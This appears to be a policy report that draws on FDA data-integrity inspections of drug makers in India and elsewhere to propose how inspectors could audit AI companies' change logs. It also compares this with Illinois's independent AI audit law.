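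Shriram Institute for Industrial Research, a Delhi laboratory that tests drugs for other companies, did not enable audit trails on its liquid chromatography instruments until an inspection was imminent, even though the FDA had already cited it for the same failing. According to the FDA's *Shriram Institute for Industrial Research* (2020), after an inspection in August 2016 the laboratory promised in writing to install audit trails. It enabled them on those instruments on about 11 October 2019, when the FDA announced its next visit, four days before investigators arrived.

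The FDA had classed the 2016 inspection as "voluntary action indicated", according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 983398*, a vendor's copy of the agency's record. This rating leaves the firm to correct its own faults. After the second inspection, Shriram's only remedy for the missing audit trails was to have an engineer check the equipment routinely. The FDA objected that this would not ensure the trails stayed on.

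### An inspector's procedure

These two cases suggest five steps for inspecting an AI company's log.

1. **Get original exports.** The inspector chooses the dates, watches an employee run the export and takes the file immediately. The inspector's own software then recomputes the hashes and compares the latest root with the copies that outside witnesses hold. An edited spreadsheet would fail this check.
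2. **Find out when logging began.** For each component and group of servers, the inspector compares the first log entry with the date the component went into service. If logging started after the inspector called, the log can't show what happened before.
3. **Trace a known change from end to end.** The inspector should learn of this change from a complaint, a public notice or an outside test, because a company can prepare a perfect example from its own log.
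4. **Make a test change.** The inspector asks for a small edit to the live service and checks what the log records.
5. **Interview staff separately.** The inspector asks the people who made and approved a change to explain it before they look at the entry.

Suppose an inspector visits the telephone company with an answer a customer received on 25 November 2026, stamped with the manifest hash 6b15f2c7. The hash leads to entry 1052, which lowered the default reasoning effort. The inspector retrieves the new settings file from storage, recomputes its hash and confirms that Priya Nair approved that exact version. The inspector then checks the original test results, including the failed trial, and the servers' reports of when they loaded the file. Finally, the inspector compares the public notice with the entry.

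Tracing one change is a weak test of whether the log is complete. If the log omits one change in ten, tracing one change at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding an omission, while tracing 30 has a 96 per cent chance. The inspector should choose the changes from the code repository or server records, not from the log.

Amina Okafor could make the test change by adding a space to the support chat's prompt on one server for five minutes. The inspector notes the time on an independent clock, then checks that the log entry has the right author, text and times, and that the server's answers carry the new hash. Okafor next tries to approve another edit by herself and to delete a log entry. Both attempts should fail, and the log should record them. The inspector should use the live service because a company could set up a demonstration system that logs perfectly.

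Interviews are less useful if the company controls what the inspector hears. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the FDA's reliance on interpreters provided by the foreign plants it inspects. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022, with later updates), the FDA planned to test independent interpreters in China but said in July 2025 that it lacked the resources to start. An inspector at an AI company who relies on the company's engineers to search its databases has a similar problem, so the inspection team needs someone who can write the searches.

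### What counts of warning letters measure

It's hard to tell how often drug makers' records are unreliable, because published figures depend heavily on which warning letters people count. In *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015 FDA* (2018), the industry group Rx-360 reviewed the 2015 letters on drug manufacturing and found data-integrity problems in 15, all about sites outside the United States. Its figures produce three very different percentages.

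| Letters included | Number | Share that cited data integrity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 30% |
| All except those to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order | 23 | 65% |
| Sites outside the United States | 19 | 79% |

A consultant who says that about 60 per cent of warning letters involve data integrity should explain which letters they counted and how they defined data integrity. One person might count only deleted or falsified results, while another might include every missing signature.

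The FDA sends warning letters only to firms where it has found serious violations, and it doesn't pick plants to inspect at random, so these percentages don't show what share of drug plants have bad records. Ten of the 15 letters went to firms in India, but Rx-360 thought this was probably because the FDA had increased its focus on India and China.

A count of every inspection avoids part of this problem. *Quality of medicines* reports the outcomes of all 255 inspections that Brazil's regulator made of foreign drug plants in 2015 and 2016. In India, 25 of 39 inspections were satisfactory and six were unsatisfactory, while in the United States, 28 of 37 were satisfactory and four were unsatisfactory. The difference in unsatisfactory results could easily be due to chance. These figures cover manufacturing as a whole, so they don't show how many plants had unreliable audit trails either.

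Even a complete count of inspections misses firms that evade detection. Inspections would lead to 20 letters if 100 firms falsified their records and inspectors caught 20 per cent of them, or if only 25 firms did so and inspectors caught 80 per cent. Inspectors caught Divi's because of highlighting and missing timestamps, but a firm that produced a convincing forgery would not appear in the letters.

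An AI inspector could measure the detection rate. With the company's permission, an engineer could try to make 20 harmless changes without leaving log entries, while the inspectors looked for them without knowing the details. If they found 15, the company's checks could miss roughly a quarter of such changes.

### Whether surprise makes a difference

The FDA has usually given foreign plants notice of an inspection but arrived unannounced at American ones. In January 2014 it began inspecting Indian plants with one business day's notice or less. Eban (2019), in an excerpt from the book *Bottle of Lies*, describes the first visit, to a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. FDA staff feared that somebody had leaked the date, so they moved the inspection from Monday to Sunday. Investigators found dozens of workers backdating forms to prepare for Monday, and a notebook listing the documents they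 needed to forge.

At another plant, investigators found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist. According to Eban, the share of inspections given the FDA's most serious rating, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60 per cent during the programme. This is a relative increase, such as from 10 to about 16 per cent.

The Ranbaxy visit shows how a firm can use advance notice to falsify records. The 60 per cent figure is weaker evidence of how much surprise helps, because the FDA might also have chosen more suspicious plants or sent stricter investigators. GAO reports that the FDA ended the programme in 2015 partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating the results. Until June 2020, the agency's database had no field for whether an inspection was unannounced.

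The choice of plants can affect this rating, as it did during the pandemic. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the share of inspections with the most serious rating rose from 13 per cent in fiscal year 2019 to 30 per cent in 2021. But the FDA had stopped most routine inspections and was concentrating on urgent ones and plants with known or suspected problems. The total number of inspections fell from 1,671 to 365, so the number with the most serious rating fell from roughly 220 to 110.

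In March 2022, the FDA began a better-designed trial in India and China. The agency plans about 250 unannounced inspections (no more than 72 hours' notice) and 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024, it had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones. GAO says the FDA expected the final evaluation to take several years. Pharma Manufacturing reports the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025.

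The trial may not settle the question even if the FDA completes it. Suppose 13 per cent of announced inspections end in the worst rating, and the rate for unannounced inspections is 60 per cent higher, at 20.8 per cent. With 250 inspections in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so the trial has about a 65 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent level. The FDA also sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection for safety, whereas most earlier inspections had one. If the announced inspections still have one, any difference could be due to the second investigator.

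A plant can also do a lot in 72 hours. One investigator told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." An AI company could switch on logging in minutes.

The FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections beyond the trial. In August 2026, it reported that the unannounced share at its India office had risen from 47 per cent in fiscal year 2025 to 87 per cent so far in 2026. The second figure covers 76 inspections, so about ten had advance notice. This may be sensible policy, but it leaves few announced routine inspections to compare with the unannounced ones.

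The estimated effect of surprise inspections is smaller in restaurants. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) found that they detected 7.75 per cent more violations overall and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious ones. The effect could be larger for an AI company, because a missing log is easier to fix in a few minutes than a dirty kitchen, but restaurant data cannot establish its size.

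Inspection results may also depend on the inspector. In June 2024, the chairs of a House committee and two subcommittees wrote to the FDA about "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in its foreign programme, as quoted by Pharma Manufacturing. The variation could come from differences between plants or between investigators. An AI inspection programme should therefore have two teams independently inspect some of the same logs, to see whether they find the same faults.

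### When a firm is cited again

A firm may not fix a fault that inspectors find, or look for the same fault at its other sites. The FDA cited three Intas plants after inspections between 2022 and 2025. After the Sanand inspection, investigators went to a second plant nearby, at Matoda, in May 2023. Workers there examined injectable drugs by eye and counted particles and other defects. Since 2021, they had altered the counts many times to keep batches within the rejection limits and avoid an investigation.

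At least nine workers had repeatedly recorded identical numbers of defects. Real counts would normally vary, so a reviewer comparing the records could have noticed the pattern. Managers failed to act on the falsified data, and quality assurance did not properly review the records. The FDA wrote in its November 2023 letter that it had made similar observations at the plant in 2019 and that Intas had proposed specific remedies then.

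The FDA put the Matoda plant on import alert and told Intas's executives to assess the company's operations worldwide. In September 2025, investigators found that a supplier had altered signed batch records at the third plant, Dehradun. Neither the first two inspections nor the requested assessment had ensured reliable records there, though Intas may have improved in other ways, and the FDA may have looked harder after the earlier findings.

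USV, another Indian drug maker, also had problems at more than one site. The FDA warned it in 2014 about backdated records in Mumbai and listed the issues its consultant should address. According to RAPS, a later warning letter describes 25 deleted test results at USV, which the company found because the audit trails of two sterility-testing instruments had recorded the deletions. Some warnings are resolved. For example, the FDA closed its case against Hospira's Liscate plant about two years after warning it. But published letters make failures easier to find than lasting improvements.

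The FDA asked Divi's, Shriram and Intas for many of the same remedies, which an AI company could adapt.

| What the FDA asks for | What an AI company could do |
|---|---|
| An investigation of all relevant laboratories and systems, with reasons for any exclusion | Cover every product, server group and experiment, including staff builds |
| Interviews with current and former employees, preferably by an independent expert | Interview engineers, contractors and suppliers who could change the service |
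| An independent review of past data | Compare old logs with response stamps, code and billing data |
| An assessment of the risk to patients | Identify which customers received answers from an unlogged version and what they relied on |
| A statement of whether those responsible can still influence data | Check their access to the log, the release system and the approval rules |
| Interim protection, such as recalls and notices to customers | Restore a known version and tell customers which dates were affected |

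The FDA also asked Intas to have a qualified consultant carry out extensive annual audits for at least two years after Intas had completed its data-integrity plan. An AI company could apply the same rule after a serious logging failure, with test changes throughout the two years. Shriram had to provide an independent review of three years of failed results, which had to cover whether it had told the affected customers.

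These remedies are reasonable, but the letters don't show which ones work. To find out, researchers would have to compare later inspections of similar firms that carried out different remedies. Simply comparing firms that hired consultants with those that didn't would be misleading, because firms with worse problems are more likely to need them.

Penalties can also have exceptions. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang et al., 2025) reports that over a dozen years the FDA exempted at least 22 foreign factories from import bans so they could keep shipping some drugs to the United States. In one case, the agency exempted more than 20 drugs from a ban after inspectors described a "cascade of failure". A regulator might face similar pressure to let an AI company keep running a service that hospitals depend on.

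### How AI differs from drug manufacturing

AI systems change much more often than the FDA inspects drug plants. In fiscal year 2023, the agency carried out 1,065 inspections and had about 4,700 plants on its list. At that rate, it would take almost four and a half years to visit each plant once. An AI company that made 200 changes a day would make about 325,000 in that time, and even an annual inspection would have to cover 73,000. An inspector can read only a small fraction of those changes and must rely mainly on testing whether the logging system works.

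Inspections of AI companies could be more frequent, though, because there are far fewer large AI developers than drug plants and much of the work doesn't require travel. A company could give inspectors permanent read-only access to its log so that they could check it without warning. Inspectors would still need to visit occasionally, since the company controls what its software displays.

An agency that inspected AI companies would also need enough people with the right skills. GAO found that the FDA had 51 vacancies for drug investigators in June 2024, including seven of the nine positions in its China office. The FDA hired 105 people into its general pool in less than three years and lost the same number. An AI inspection agency would have to compete with AI companies for engineers.

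Another difference is that a drug maker can keep part of a batch and test it later. Intas recalled some products after finding particles in samples it had retained, so the physical drug provided evidence that did not depend on the workers' counts. A regulator can also buy a drug and test it. Roy (2026) reports in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* that the FDA, which had periodically tested only a sample of drugs, plans to do more of these tests.

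A saved chatbot answer is less useful than a saved tablet because it's only one output, and another version might have produced the same words. It's better to keep the old weights, prompt, settings and software, which an inspector could run thousands of times without using them up. If the company deletes any of these, an outsider usually can't reconstruct the old system. The inspector should therefore choose an old manifest and ask the company to restore the version it describes.

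The biggest legal difference from drug makers is that no US regulator has a general right to enter an AI company and read its change log. State attorneys general can subpoena records, as they did from OpenAI in June 2026, but they do so to investigate particular concerns, not as a routine inspection. Without a legal duty to cooperate, a company can respond to a request for its log as Divi's did and suffer little beyond bad publicity.

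### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The fictional telephone company would not qualify, because it doesn't train models of that size.

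The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. A developer's framework describes how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights against unauthorised changes, so an auditor might examine the log of changes to those weights. But the law doesn't require a log of every prompt edit, and an edit like the one to Grok in May 2025 could easily fall outside the audit.

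The report must describe any material deviations, the audit's methods and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls". A developer and its auditor could take the term to include the accounts, approvals and logs that govern changes, or only committees and written policies.

These audits give outsiders less power than an FDA inspection does.

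| | FDA drug inspection | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | The FDA | The developer, which also pays them |
| Notice | Usually none in the United States; varies abroad | The developer arranges the audit |
| Copying records | The FDA may copy them | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
| Possible consequence of refusing | The drugs count as adulterated | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
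| Publication | Warning letters, with some details removed | A summary and a redacted report |

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the law. If the developer forbids copying, the auditor can't take away a full export of the log, but could check the hashes on the developer's premises using independent software and take away only the latest root to compare with the witnesses' copies.

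The law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules help, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Even a tester that is a separate company may not be independent of its customers. Shriram's head of quality assurance said it investigated failed tests only when a customer asked.

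The state may also see less than the auditor. Developers must send it a redacted report, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to obtain the full one. But the law exempts full reports the state holds from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected it to receive some. Developers must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. An explicit right to read it would let state officials check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

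A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told state officials to study a similar system. Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors, but developers would still hire the auditors who inspect them. To reduce this conflict of interest, a future law could have the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. It could also require some unannounced audits and let auditors make test changes. The Illinois law doesn't specifically provide for either.
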